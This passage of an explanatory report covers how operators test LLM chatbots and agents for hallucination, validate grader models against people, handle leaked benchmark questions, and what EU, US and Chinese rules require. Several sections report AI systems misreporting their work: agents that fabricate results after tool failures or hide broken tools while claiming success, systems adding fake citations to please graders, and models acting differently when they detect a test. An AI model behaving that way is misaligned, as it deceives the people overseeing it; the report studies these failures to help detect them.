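*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of everyday practice, based on interviews with 19 people who build products on LLMs in fields including health care, law and municipal services. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the product and judging its answers by feel. Seventeen collected user feedback, and 15 worked with subject experts. Eleven had tried to turn their methods into a reusable system, but most had not got as far as they wanted. Only six described documenting and sharing what they had learned.

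Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary way to discover what a formal test should measure. Their argument is persuasive for early development, but a vibe check produces no score to compare with a threshold and often leaves no record for an outsider to examine. They also found in interviews that teams often collected test results but could not tell whether the prompt, the retriever or the model had caused a failure, a problem that component tests and retrieval logs address.

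Nineteen interviews cannot show how common a practice is. Van der Maden and colleagues also describe an earlier study at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3 percent of teams had proper ways to evaluate their LLM products. Manual testing took up 76.6 percent of the effort. Microsoft has more money and expertise than most operators, but practices may have improved since that study.

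Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025, analysed responses from the 86 whose agents were in use or on trial, and conducted 20 detailed case studies. They found that 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the output, and that 75 percent of teams used no formal benchmark, relying instead on expert feedback or on trying different versions with real users to compare them. They recruited respondents through conferences, an online course and professional networks, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry.

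Companies that sell testing have published larger or newer surveys, though they benefit from findings that testing is inadequate. Applause, one such company, surveyed more than 1,000 developers and testers and found that 55 percent of their organisations had released AI applications or features (Knowles, 2026, *AI projects stall as testing lags behind deployment*). Digital IT News' *Applause Report* adds that 61 percent used human evaluation and 33 percent used grader models. A survey of 101 leaders at large US companies, for the testing firm QualiZeal, found a wider gap between deployment and testing. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) reports that 37 percent of those running AI in production had no named function accountable for its quality.

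In a community survey of AI engineers in 2025–26, DataTalks.Club found that 38 percent evaluated outputs manually and 31 percent did not evaluate them at all. Almost everyone in the interviews did some evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with the 31 percent, but the survey and the interviews had different respondents and questions.

Survey answers can also change suspiciously fast. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a monthly VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75 percent allowed some changes to live systems on automated test results alone, or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56 percent. Companies rarely change policy that quickly, so part of the fall may reflect a different set of respondents.

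A written policy is weak evidence that an organisation tests. The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covers 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Although 98 percent reported a formal AI policy, 47 percent of those trying or using AI agents said their company had bypassed its governance process to meet a launch deadline. Where companies conducted formal reviews before deployment, 92 percent found problems, and the reviews changed launch decisions. Companies may review their riskiest projects first, so the 92 percent does not apply to every AI system, but it suggests that companies that skip the review are launching with faults they could have found.

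## How far can automated grading and benchmark scores be trusted?

In its four release tests, the benefits operator asks each version of the chatbot 860 questions, three times each, which produces 2,580 answers. Marking them at two minutes each would take a person about 86 hours, and the marking would have to be redone after every repair. Operators therefore use a grader model, a language model that scores another model's answers. Graders are very accurate at detecting whether a chatbot declined to answer, but often much less accurate at judging whether an answer is right. The operator has to compare a grader's marks with people's to find out how accurate it is.

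### Checking a grader against people

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, describe the usual arrangement. The grader receives a question q, a reference answer r from the answer key and the chatbot's answer c, and returns a verdict v:

v = LLM(q, r, c)

To validate the grader, people mark a sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. Foo and colleagues did this for their leave-one-out tests. Two people independently labelled answers drawn from every combination of instructions and retrieval methods, and the team reworded the grader's instructions where its verdicts differed from the human labels. The best grader, GPT-4.1, made four errors in 338 judgements of whether the model had abstained. An operator that revises its grader this way should keep some labelled answers back for a final check.

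Judging whether an answer was mostly wrong proved harder. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on 206 answers, calculated from the published percentages.

| | People: mostly wrong | People: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: mostly wrong | 141 | 12 | 153 |
| Grader: acceptable | 16 | 37 | 53 |
| Total | 157 | 49 | 206 |

The grader and the people agreed on 178 of the 206 answers, or 86 percent. But even a grader that marked every answer wrong would have agreed with the people 76 percent of the time, because they judged 157 of the answers to be mostly wrong.

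Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that would arise by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

The grader marked 74.3 percent of the answers wrong, and the people marked 76.2 percent wrong. By chance, both would mark 56.6 percent of answers wrong (0.743 × 0.762) and 6.1 percent acceptable (0.257 × 0.238), for a chance agreement of 62.7 percent. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With observed agreement of 86.4 percent, it is (0.864 − 0.627)/(1 − 0.627), or about 0.64. Researchers conventionally call 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but an operator can't judge from that label whether a grader is good enough for its purpose.

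The grader counted 153 wrong answers and the people counted 157, so its two kinds of error, rejecting acceptable answers and accepting wrong ones, nearly cancelled out. They would not do so for a better chatbot. The grader rejected 12 of the 49 acceptable answers, or 24 percent. At that rate, it would report an error rate of about 27 percent for a chatbot whose true rate was 4 percent. The distortion might be smaller in practice, because a good chatbot's answers would probably be less borderline. Still, an operator cannot assume that a grader validated on poor answers will give the right total for good ones.

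The validation sample also needs plenty of wrong answers. If only four of 200 answers are wrong, a grader can miss two of them and still agree with people 99 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a grader misses no more than about 5 percent of errors, the operator needs a sample with about 60 wrong answers, all of which the grader must catch. Early versions of the chatbot are a good source of wrong answers because their errors are real. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, suggests that the source matters, because by one statistical test its grader could replace a human reviewer on solutions written by people but not on those written by AI.

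### Where graders disagree with people

Agreement depends heavily on what the grader has to decide. *BLUEX v2* (2026) checked a grader on answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) on answers about legislation, and *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) on a policy assistant for students. Sun and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grading of 50 answers to questions where the supplied text could contradict the model's memory.

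| Study | What the grader judged | Kappa with people | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Match with the answer key | 0.79 | Rejected answers that contradicted its memory |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Correctness | 0.74 (calculated) | Too strict |
| *BLUEX v2* | Whether each marking criterion was met | 0.64 to 0.69 | Too lenient |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Groundedness | 0.40 | Slightly lenient |
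| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Correctness | 0.14 | Too lenient |

Human markers do not agree perfectly either. Agreement between two human markers, measured by kappa, was 0.82 in *BLUEX v2* and 0.90 in the study by Sun and colleagues, so an automated grader that reached those levels would agree with a person about as well as another person does.

The grader in *Unjamming Deferrals* often disagreed with people about individual answers, even though its average groundedness score was 1.67 out of 2 and theirs was 1.63. An operator that compared only the averages would have thought the grader excellent. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, reported kappa values from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the grader and the criterion. An operator should therefore validate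 each criterion separately.

Measured agreement also depends on which human markers the grader is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which automated graders agreed with experts 66 to 96 percent of the time. One grader agreed with at least one expert on 83 percent of answers but with the majority of experts on only 51 percent, and a supplier could truthfully quote either figure.

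Graders do better with narrow questions. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) limited its grader to yes-or-no judgments of whether an answer was correct, and the grader disagreed with people on one of 100 checked outputs. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a grader given notes on each goal an AI system had to reach achieved a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. "Does the answer give the 14-day deadline?" is therefore a better question for a grader than "Is this a good answer?"

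### Graders that rely on their own memory

A grader is a language model, so it can rely on its memory when it should follow the answer key. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a passage recommends treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether one can treat a toothache without a dentist, and the answer in the key was yes, in line with the passage. GPT-4o marked a matching answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was to compare the answer with the key.

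Lee and colleagues measured this bias by replacing correct answers in the key with wrong ones and asking 13 graders to mark against the altered key. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a grader fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent. Its most serious problem was rejecting answers that matched the altered key. Accuracy fell less when the replacements were more plausible, but GPT-4o still lost 22 points on the same questions. Asking graders to reason step by step, showing them examples and giving them detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

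GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. Sun and colleagues suspect the bias may be worse in the most advanced models, because conflicts easily disrupted GPT-5.2 when it answered questions. However, they did not test GPT-5.2 as a grader, while Lee and colleagues did test GPT-5 as one, so the direct evidence is more encouraging. Larger models were sometimes more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

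This bias would affect the cases that matter most to the benefits agency. When the savings limit falls from 16,000 to 12,000 euros, a grader that learned the old limit in training may reject the right answer. The test that changes the limit to 13,750 euros deliberately creates the same conflict. The operator can avoid the problem by using ordinary software to check whether an answer contains the expected figure. For rules that can't be reduced to a figure or a date, it can first test the grader on a few altered answer keys.

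### Grading without an answer key

Once a chatbot is in use, claimants' questions arrive without reference answers. Foo and colleagues tested whether a model with web search could grade answers without them. They had Gemini check GPT-4o's answers from their leave-one-out tests against search results. Gemini rated 59 percent of the answers that were mostly wrong as factual, flagged 21 percent as false and was uncertain about the rest. But 99 percent of the answers it flagged as false were mostly wrong.

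The 59 percent figure should be read with care because the labels came from the GPT-4.1 grader, which makes mistakes and counted an answer as mostly wrong if it left out a condition that affects eligibility. A search-based checker may find every statement in such an answer to be true, yet the omission can harm a claimant as much as a false statement. An operator could use such a checker to withhold answers that it flags, but a pass is weak evidence that an answer is right.

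The operator can also use graders to score live answers for compliance with rules. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents an open-source system that scores replies on criteria such as privacy and transparency. The system combines the scores using weights the operator sets, and stops sending questions to a model that falls below a minimum on any criterion. The aim is to measure compliance continuously instead of declaring it once at launch.

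The graders are the weak point. Dussert tested four small open models on 49 labelled cases, each with four yes-or-no questions. Average agreement with the labels ranged from 51.5 to 69.1 percent, so the worst grader did little better than chance, and none reached the 70 percent that Dussert required. Changing the order of the questions cut one grader's agreement on privacy from 77.5 to 52.5 percent. Assigning each criterion to the grader that handled it best raised overall agreement to 72.6 percent, but Dussert chose and scored the graders on the same cases, which inflates the result. Larger models might do better, but small ones can run on an operator's own computers, which matters to an agency that cannot send claimants' data elsewhere.

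Even with a better grader, a rise in the chatbot's failure rate would be hard to detect. Suppose claimants ask 770 high-stakes questions a week, and the grader makes errors at the rates in the GPT-4.1 table. If the failure rate doubled from 2 to 4 percent, the share of answers flagged would rise only from about 26 to 27 percent, well within normal weekly variation. Flags are more useful for choosing which answers staff should read. At a failure rate of 4 percent, about 13 percent of flagged answers would be wrong, so staff would find errors three times as fast as in a random sample.

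### Safeguards for graders

Commey recommends four safeguards:

- No model grades its own answers.
- The operator fixes the required level of agreement with people before measuring it.
- The operator validates the grader again whenever its provider updates it.
- Graders screen answers and catch declines between versions, but do not have the final say in high-stakes decisions.

The evidence for the ban on self-grading is mixed. According to Commey's summary of earlier research, graders favour models from their own family by roughly 10 to 25 percent, but the four graders that Dussert tested scored their own answers no higher than other models' answers. Still, using a grader from another family is easy, and it is also less likely to repeat the chatbot's factual errors.

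Commey suggests requiring, for example, a correlation above 0.7 between automated and human scores. The benefits agency would do better to set separate limits on how often the grader passes wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, because a wrong answer that passes may reach a claimant, while a rejected right answer takes a few minutes of staff time.

### Leaked test questions

A benchmark score can mislead even when every answer is graded accurately, because the model may have seen the questions in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. Developers may collect the benchmark's files along with other web data, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions. They may include similar questions in later training, and some deliberately add test questions to raise their models' scores.

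*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that the problem has recently become much worse. In its tests, four public base models (models that have had only the first stage of training) were given a few questions from each of 20 benchmarks and left to continue the text. Some models reproduced other questions from the same benchmark in full, with the options and answers. The paper also describes audits in which an AI agent, in 23 percent of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it. The agent's predecessor had never done so.

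The paper proposes recalculating each score with every leaked question marked wrong. If a model answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 100 of those 700 had leaked, its score would fall from 70 to 60 percent. This method is harsh, because the model might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly anyway. It also cannot correct for undetected leaks, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical essay, cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect leaks. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies from the training data is not enough, because paraphrases and fragments of solutions may remain.

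A more dependable remedy is to use questions the model cannot have seen. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends unpublished variants of a benchmark, or test sets written after the developer collected the training data. Older public scores still carry some information. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that their value depends on the benchmark's age, exposure and difficulty, and that hard questions written by specialists are less likely to have leaked than easy ones.

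The benefits operator is less exposed because it writes its own questions. It should keep them off the public web and make sure the developer does not train on them. The policy entries are public, so the model may well have memorized the answers, but the leave-one-out test is designed to detect that.

### Wording, unfamiliar users and gamed targets

Small changes in wording or question order can greatly change the results of both chatbots and graders, so the operator should ask each important question in several ways. Commey notes that this can reveal errors even without an answer key, since a chatbot that gives different deadlines in reply to two versions of one question must be wrong at least once. The grader's instructions should stay fixed, because otherwise a change in the score may come from the grader rather than the chatbot.

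Public benchmarks can differ from the questions an operator's users ask, and a model's scores can vary widely even between related subjects. When Foo and colleagues tested GPT-4o without giving it any documents, 51 percent of its answers on driver education were at least partly correct, compared with 16 percent on immigration.

The benefits operator already draws its test questions from real enquiries, and it should also weight the results by how often each kind occurs. Suppose the benefits chatbot answers 98 percent of routine questions correctly but only 80 percent of questions about appeals. A test split equally between the two gives 89 percent. If nine in ten claimants ask routine questions and the rest ask about appeals, the chatbot's accuracy in use is about 96 percent. The agency needs both the overall figure and the 80 percent, because the weighted average hides the lower accuracy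 on appeals.

When a score decides whether a product can launch, its developers have a reason to raise the score by any available means. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes leaking from "benchmaxxing", in which developers tune a model towards a benchmark without using its test questions. Application teams can do something similar by accident if they keep reusing the same test questions. Commey warns that a system may add fake citations if the grader rewards citations. A chatbot could likewise raise its groundedness score without helping users by pasting whole policy entries into its answers.

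There is less evidence on how often this happens in ordinary organisations than on leaks into public benchmarks. The defences take little enough effort to be worth using anyway. Someone who is not responsible for the launch date can hold back a set of questions, use it only for the release decision and replace it regularly. Pairing measures that tend to trade off against each other, such as groundedness and completeness, also helps.

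### Do these tests carry over to agents?

Suppose the operator upgrades the benefits chatbot to an agent that can report pay rises for claimants. It must find the rule, fill in the online form, submit it and tell the claimant the result. If the form service returns an error and the agent says "Your change has been reported", the statement can be shown to be false only by checking the record of the agent's actions, because it doesn't conflict with any policy entry.

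Question-and-answer tests check an agent's final message but can miss what happened before it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes agents that invent facts while planning, pass made-up values to a tool or misread what the tool returns. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) adds that testers need the history of the run to detect some hallucinations, such as a "memory" of something that never happened. Small error rates also accumulate, so an agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time has only an 82 percent chance of completing ten independent steps without an error.

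*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents for hallucination by looking for actions that contradict the agent's instructions, its history or what it can currently observe. Because agents rarely take the same path twice, the researchers froze runs just before a likely mistake and asked each model for the next action. One agent had to message two colleagues, Mark and Mike, about their passwords. It failed to switch conversations, did not notice, and sent Mark's information to Mike.

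Models from 2024 and 2025 hallucinated in 29 to 44 percent of these frozen situations, excluding two models with incomplete results. The researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, so the figures do not show how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work. The grader was also only 76 percent accurate against human labels. Freezing a run makes the test repeatable, but it cannot show whether an agent would later notice its mistake or make it worse. Zhang and colleagues call for tests that let the agent continue.

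More recent work examines complete runs. *StateMirror* (2026) confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls among about 121,000 actions by coding agents, or 8 percent. Most of the runs had failed, so the share in successful work may be lower. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the step that caused a wrong result, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the result right. The best model found it in 41 percent of cases. GPT-5's success rate fell from 40 percent on short runs to 24 percent on long ones. These were hard cases, because the researchers had kept only runs on which four graders disagreed. Initial agreement among people on the step was 78 percent.

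Scoring an agent only on whether it completed the task has the same flaw as accuracy scores that reward guessing. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that an agent that invents a result after a tool fails gets the same score as one that reports the failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) instead checks an agent's reports against the records of its tool use. It also describes earlier work in which researchers broke tools or removed files and found that agents concealed the problem and reported success.

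The benefits operator can borrow that method. Just as it removes an entry to see whether the chatbot reports the gap, it can disable the form service in a test copy to see whether the agent reports that it could not submit the form. Software can check the agent's report against the service's log, so this test does not need a grader. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so the test copy should look as much like the live service as possible.

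### What a score can support in a release decision

The benefits director has scores from four tests, and they do not all need the same amount of human checking.

| Test | How to mark it | What people should read |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain questions | Software looks for the standard refusal | A sample of the refusals |
| Leave-one-out questions | A grader decides only whether the chatbot declined | Every answer that was not a refusal |
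| High-stakes enquiries | Software checks figures and dates | All 900 answers, which takes about 30 hours |
| Ordinary enquiries | A validated grader compares answers with the key | Every failure and a random 100 of the passes |

With these checks, the scores are good grounds for rejecting a version that misses its threshold, once people have confirmed that the failures are real. The scores can also show whether the second version is better than the first, if the same grader marked both. If the grader has changed, the operator should have the new one mark the first version's saved answers too.

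A pass is weaker evidence than a confirmed failure. Leaked questions, lenient graders and gaming all make a system look better than it is, while a single confirmed wrong deadline shows that the chatbot can give wrong deadlines. A passing score justifies launching the tested version, with monitoring, for the kinds of enquiry in the test, but not telling claimants that any particular answer is correct or letting the chatbot submit forms. Whatever the score, the director has to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable and defend that decision.

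## What do laws and official standards require?

As of December 2026, none of the main AI rules in the European Union, the United States, China or Australia sets a maximum hallucination rate, so the benefits director has to decide how many wrong answers to accept. Nor do any of them require a test of whether a chatbot answers from its documents or from memory. Some do require work on accuracy, as well as records that a supervisor can demand.

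A law binds everyone within its scope. A technical standard is a set of requirements that an expert body has agreed on. Organisations usually don't have to follow it unless a law or contract refers to it. Guidance such as IMDA's Starter Kit is not binding.

### Who has duties under the EU's AI Act?

The *EU AI Act* (2024) imposes duties in proportion to risk. It bans a few uses of AI, places detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems and places few requirements on most others. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

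Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) shortens the two terms to "developers" and "users", which can mislead. If a company builds the benefits chatbot and the agency launches it under the agency's own name, the agency may well be the provider even though it wrote no code, because it had the system developed. The company that trained the underlying model is the provider of that model. A claimant who types in a question is neither a provider nor a deployer.

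### The accuracy duty for high-risk systems

The Act's accuracy duty covers only high-risk systems. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires them to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use it.

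Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not mention hallucination, and the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy. A chatbot's provider could declare the share of questions answered correctly, which rewards guessing, or groundedness, which gives full marks to an answer copied from the wrong entry. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but not to set a pass mark. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

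Article 15 covers knowledge reliance only by implication. A chatbot that keeps giving the old savings limit after the entry changes has arguably failed to perform consistently over its lifecycle. An altered-entry test would be good evidence of this, but the article doesn't require providers to run one.

Article 9 comes closer to a release gate because it requires the provider to test a high-risk system before launch, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. IMDA gives much the same advice, but Article 9 is legally binding. The provider still chooses the metric and the threshold, so it can set a lenient test, though it will have to defend its choice as appropriate to the system's purpose.

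The technical documentation must include test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and give it to the national authority on request. For most uses on the high-risk list, including public benefits, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to see the reports before launch.

### Is an ordinary chatbot high-risk?

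An ordinary chatbot that answers customers' questions falls outside the accuracy duty. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses by the system's purpose, regardless of how convincingly it can state a falsehood. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Whether the benefits chatbot counts as high-risk depends on what the agency has it do. The table gives a plausible reading of the law, which is not settled.

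| What the chatbot does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Explains the rules in the 300 entries | Outside the accuracy duty |
| Asks about a claimant's income and savings, then tells her whether she qualifies | Arguably high-risk, because it evaluates eligibility, even if a caseworker decides later |
| Recommends a decision to a caseworker | Probably high-risk |
| Processes a pay rise and reduces the payment | High-risk |

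A provider can claim an exemption if a listed system performs only a narrow procedural task or otherwise poses no significant risk. Systems that profile people, for instance by automatically assessing their finances, cannot be exempted. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the Commission's proposal for this year's amendments dropped the duty to register exempt systems, but that the EU's legislators kept it. An agency's claim to the exemption will therefore be on public record.

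This boundary is a poor guide to the harm a hallucination can do. A claimant who misses an appeal because a chatbot invented a deadline may lose as much money as one whom an eligibility tool wrongly rejects. The argument for the boundary is that it limits compliance costs. If the accuracy duty covered every chatbot, a furniture shop would have to keep signed test reports for ten years on how its chatbot answers questions about delivery times. Extending the duty only to chatbots that public bodies use to explain people's legal rights would avoid most of that cost, but the Act does not do this.

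The main duty for an explanatory chatbot, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, including text. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, providers of systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Neither duty concerns whether an answer is true. An operator outside the accuracy duty can still be sued over what its chatbot told someone.

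### What the digital omnibus delayed

The accuracy duty was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. On 24 July the EU published the "digital omnibus" on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved the duty's start date and took effect three days later. The table combines Cooley's account with the dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the EU's AI Office since 2 August 2026 |
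| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Accuracy duty for listed uses, such as benefit decisions | From 2 December 2027 |
| Accuracy duty for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

A system lawfully on the market before the new requirements apply to it need not meet them until its provider makes a significant design change. Replacing the model underlying an LLM-based service could well be such a change. Cooley also gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that was the final date for systems already in service to comply, so the agency should not treat it as permission to launch a new eligibility tool in 2029 without the required tests.

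The EU delayed the duty mainly because the technical standards were late. A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement into specific steps, and a provider that follows one can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the high-risk requirements took effect. Cooley expected work on both to continue during the delay. A European hallucination test would most likely appear in these standards, because Article 15 doesn't specify how to measure accuracy. Without them, a provider will have to meet an accuracy duty but has no official method for measuring the accuracy of a chatbot's free-text answers.

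### Duties for general-purpose models

Article 53 already requires model developers to document how they trained and tested a model and what the evaluations found. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, can demand this documentation. Developers must also tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must evaluate them with standardised methods and try to provoke failures. The Act sets no hallucination test for either group. A developer could meet the documentation duty with a simple accuracy score, although a file that omitted a known tendency to invent answers would describe the model's limitations poorly.

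The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. Its safety chapter focuses on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the traits that can contribute to systemic risk, but it specifies no question set, metric or limit.

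The benefits operator is entitled to a description of the model's limitations, but not to the full file that the AI Office can see. If the operator wants counts of the model's right, wrong and declined answers, it has to negotiate for them in the contract.

Which body supervises an AI system depends on who developed the system and the model it runs on. Cooley explains that the AI Office alone supervises a system when the same company or group develops both the system and its general-purpose model, with exceptions for sectors such as policing and finance. ChatGPT fits that description. A national authority would supervise the benefits chatbot, which runs on a bought-in model, while the AI Office would supervise the model. To trace a wrong answer to its cause, the national authority might need records from the chatbot's operator and from a model developer that it does not directly supervise.

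### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The main American documents come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes standards and measurement methods. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. It groups an organisation's work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) notes that the 2023 framework calls for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

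NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement from July 2024, addresses hallucination under the name "confabulation". NIST defines this as false content that a system presents with confidence, including output that departs from the user's input or contradicts the system's earlier statements. The definition therefore covers both the imaginary tribunal and the unsupported exemption for students. The profile's many suggested actions include comparing outputs with known correct answers, checking sources and citations before deployment, and considering a model's benchmark results before combining it with retrieval.

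An operator that followed these suggestions would have tested for hallucination, though not under that name. It might not have tested knowledge reliance, because the 16,000-euro answer would pass such checks until the entry changed. NIST does not specify a number of questions or a threshold, and it does not inspect organisations that use the profile.

Voluntary guidance can acquire legal weight when a law refers to it. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an anonymous reference page, lists state laws that protect companies which follow the framework. The clearest case is Texas, whose AI law took effect in January 2026. It offers a defence to a company that substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile and finds its own violation through an internal review, which gives companies a reason to keep records of testing. But the law prohibits specific abuses, such as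 deliberately encouraging self-harm, and an unintentionally false answer about benefits is not a violation.

The framework may change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists a task from the government's AI Action Plan to remove the framework's references to misinformation and other subjects. AI Era had seen no revised version by April 2026. The generative AI profile treats confabulation and misinformation as separate risks, so NIST could carry out the task without changing its guidance on confabulation.

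#### How to run a benchmark

NIST's newer documents are about how to test well, whatever the subject. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. It is voluntary, and its main audience is technical staff at developers, at organisations that deploy AI and at outside testing bodies. The draft covers three stages:

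1. Define the aim of the evaluation and choose benchmarks.
2. Set up and run the tests.
3. Analyse and report the results.

These practices apply to hallucination benchmarks as much as to mathematics benchmarks, but they do not require anyone to use a hallucination benchmark. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim and asked for views on when other methods are more useful.

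A companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. ExecutiveGov reports that the two can differ and need different calculations. For example, the 3-point margin of error on the operator's 200-question test applies to accuracy on the wider range of enquiries, which is what matters to the director.

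NIST proposes estimating such figures with generalised linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b

where a is the model's ability and b is the easiness of the question. The analyst treats the benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population in which b varies. If a is 2 and b is 1, p is about 95 percent; for a harder question with b at −1, it is about 73 percent. NIST tried the approach on data from 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The estimates depend on specifying the model correctly, though.

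Another draft, AI 200-2, covers complete test programmes. It sets out four stages for designing a "TEVV-Athlon", a customised series of tests to measure the qualities an organisation cares about. The benefits operator could include knowledge reliance among those qualities and the leave-one-out test among the tests, but the framework does not require it to. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

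International guidance has similar limits. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that work on AI measurement, issued a best-practice document on automated evaluations in July. It does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, so an agency cannot use it to decide whether 95 percent is good enough.

More formal standards are at an early stage. NIST is preparing "zero drafts", proposals that it hands to standards organisations to develop further. One, on testing, is still an outline, while another, on documenting models and data, has reached a first public draft. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, which addresses leaked test questions. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will begin with models that interpret images as well as text, so for now it offers little to the buyer of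 a benefits chatbot.

#### The June 2026 executive order

A presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the result works like a licensing system in practice.

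The order deals with cybersecurity and frontier models, and early access does not create a duty to test for factual reliability. Government testers might still check a model for hallucination while they have it, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The framework applies to models before release, so it does not cover a benefits chatbot built months later with its own retriever and entries.

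### Numeric tests in China

China has a legal duty on accuracy and official tests with pass marks, but most of the pass marks are for things other than accuracy. The duty comes from the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which have been in force since 15 August 2023 and bind anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. The measures would cover the benefits chatbot even if it only explained the rules, whereas the EU's accuracy duty would not. They would not cover a tool that only caseworkers used.

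Article 4 of China's generative AI measures requires providers to take effective steps to increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content. An earlier draft, the Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), had required the content to be accurate. The change was realistic, since no developer can guarantee that every answer is true, but it means a provider can meet the requirement through its efforts, without showing that its error rate has fallen.

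Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can require any provider to explain its training data and algorithms and to give technical assistance. The authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service.

#### What the 90 percent pass mark measures

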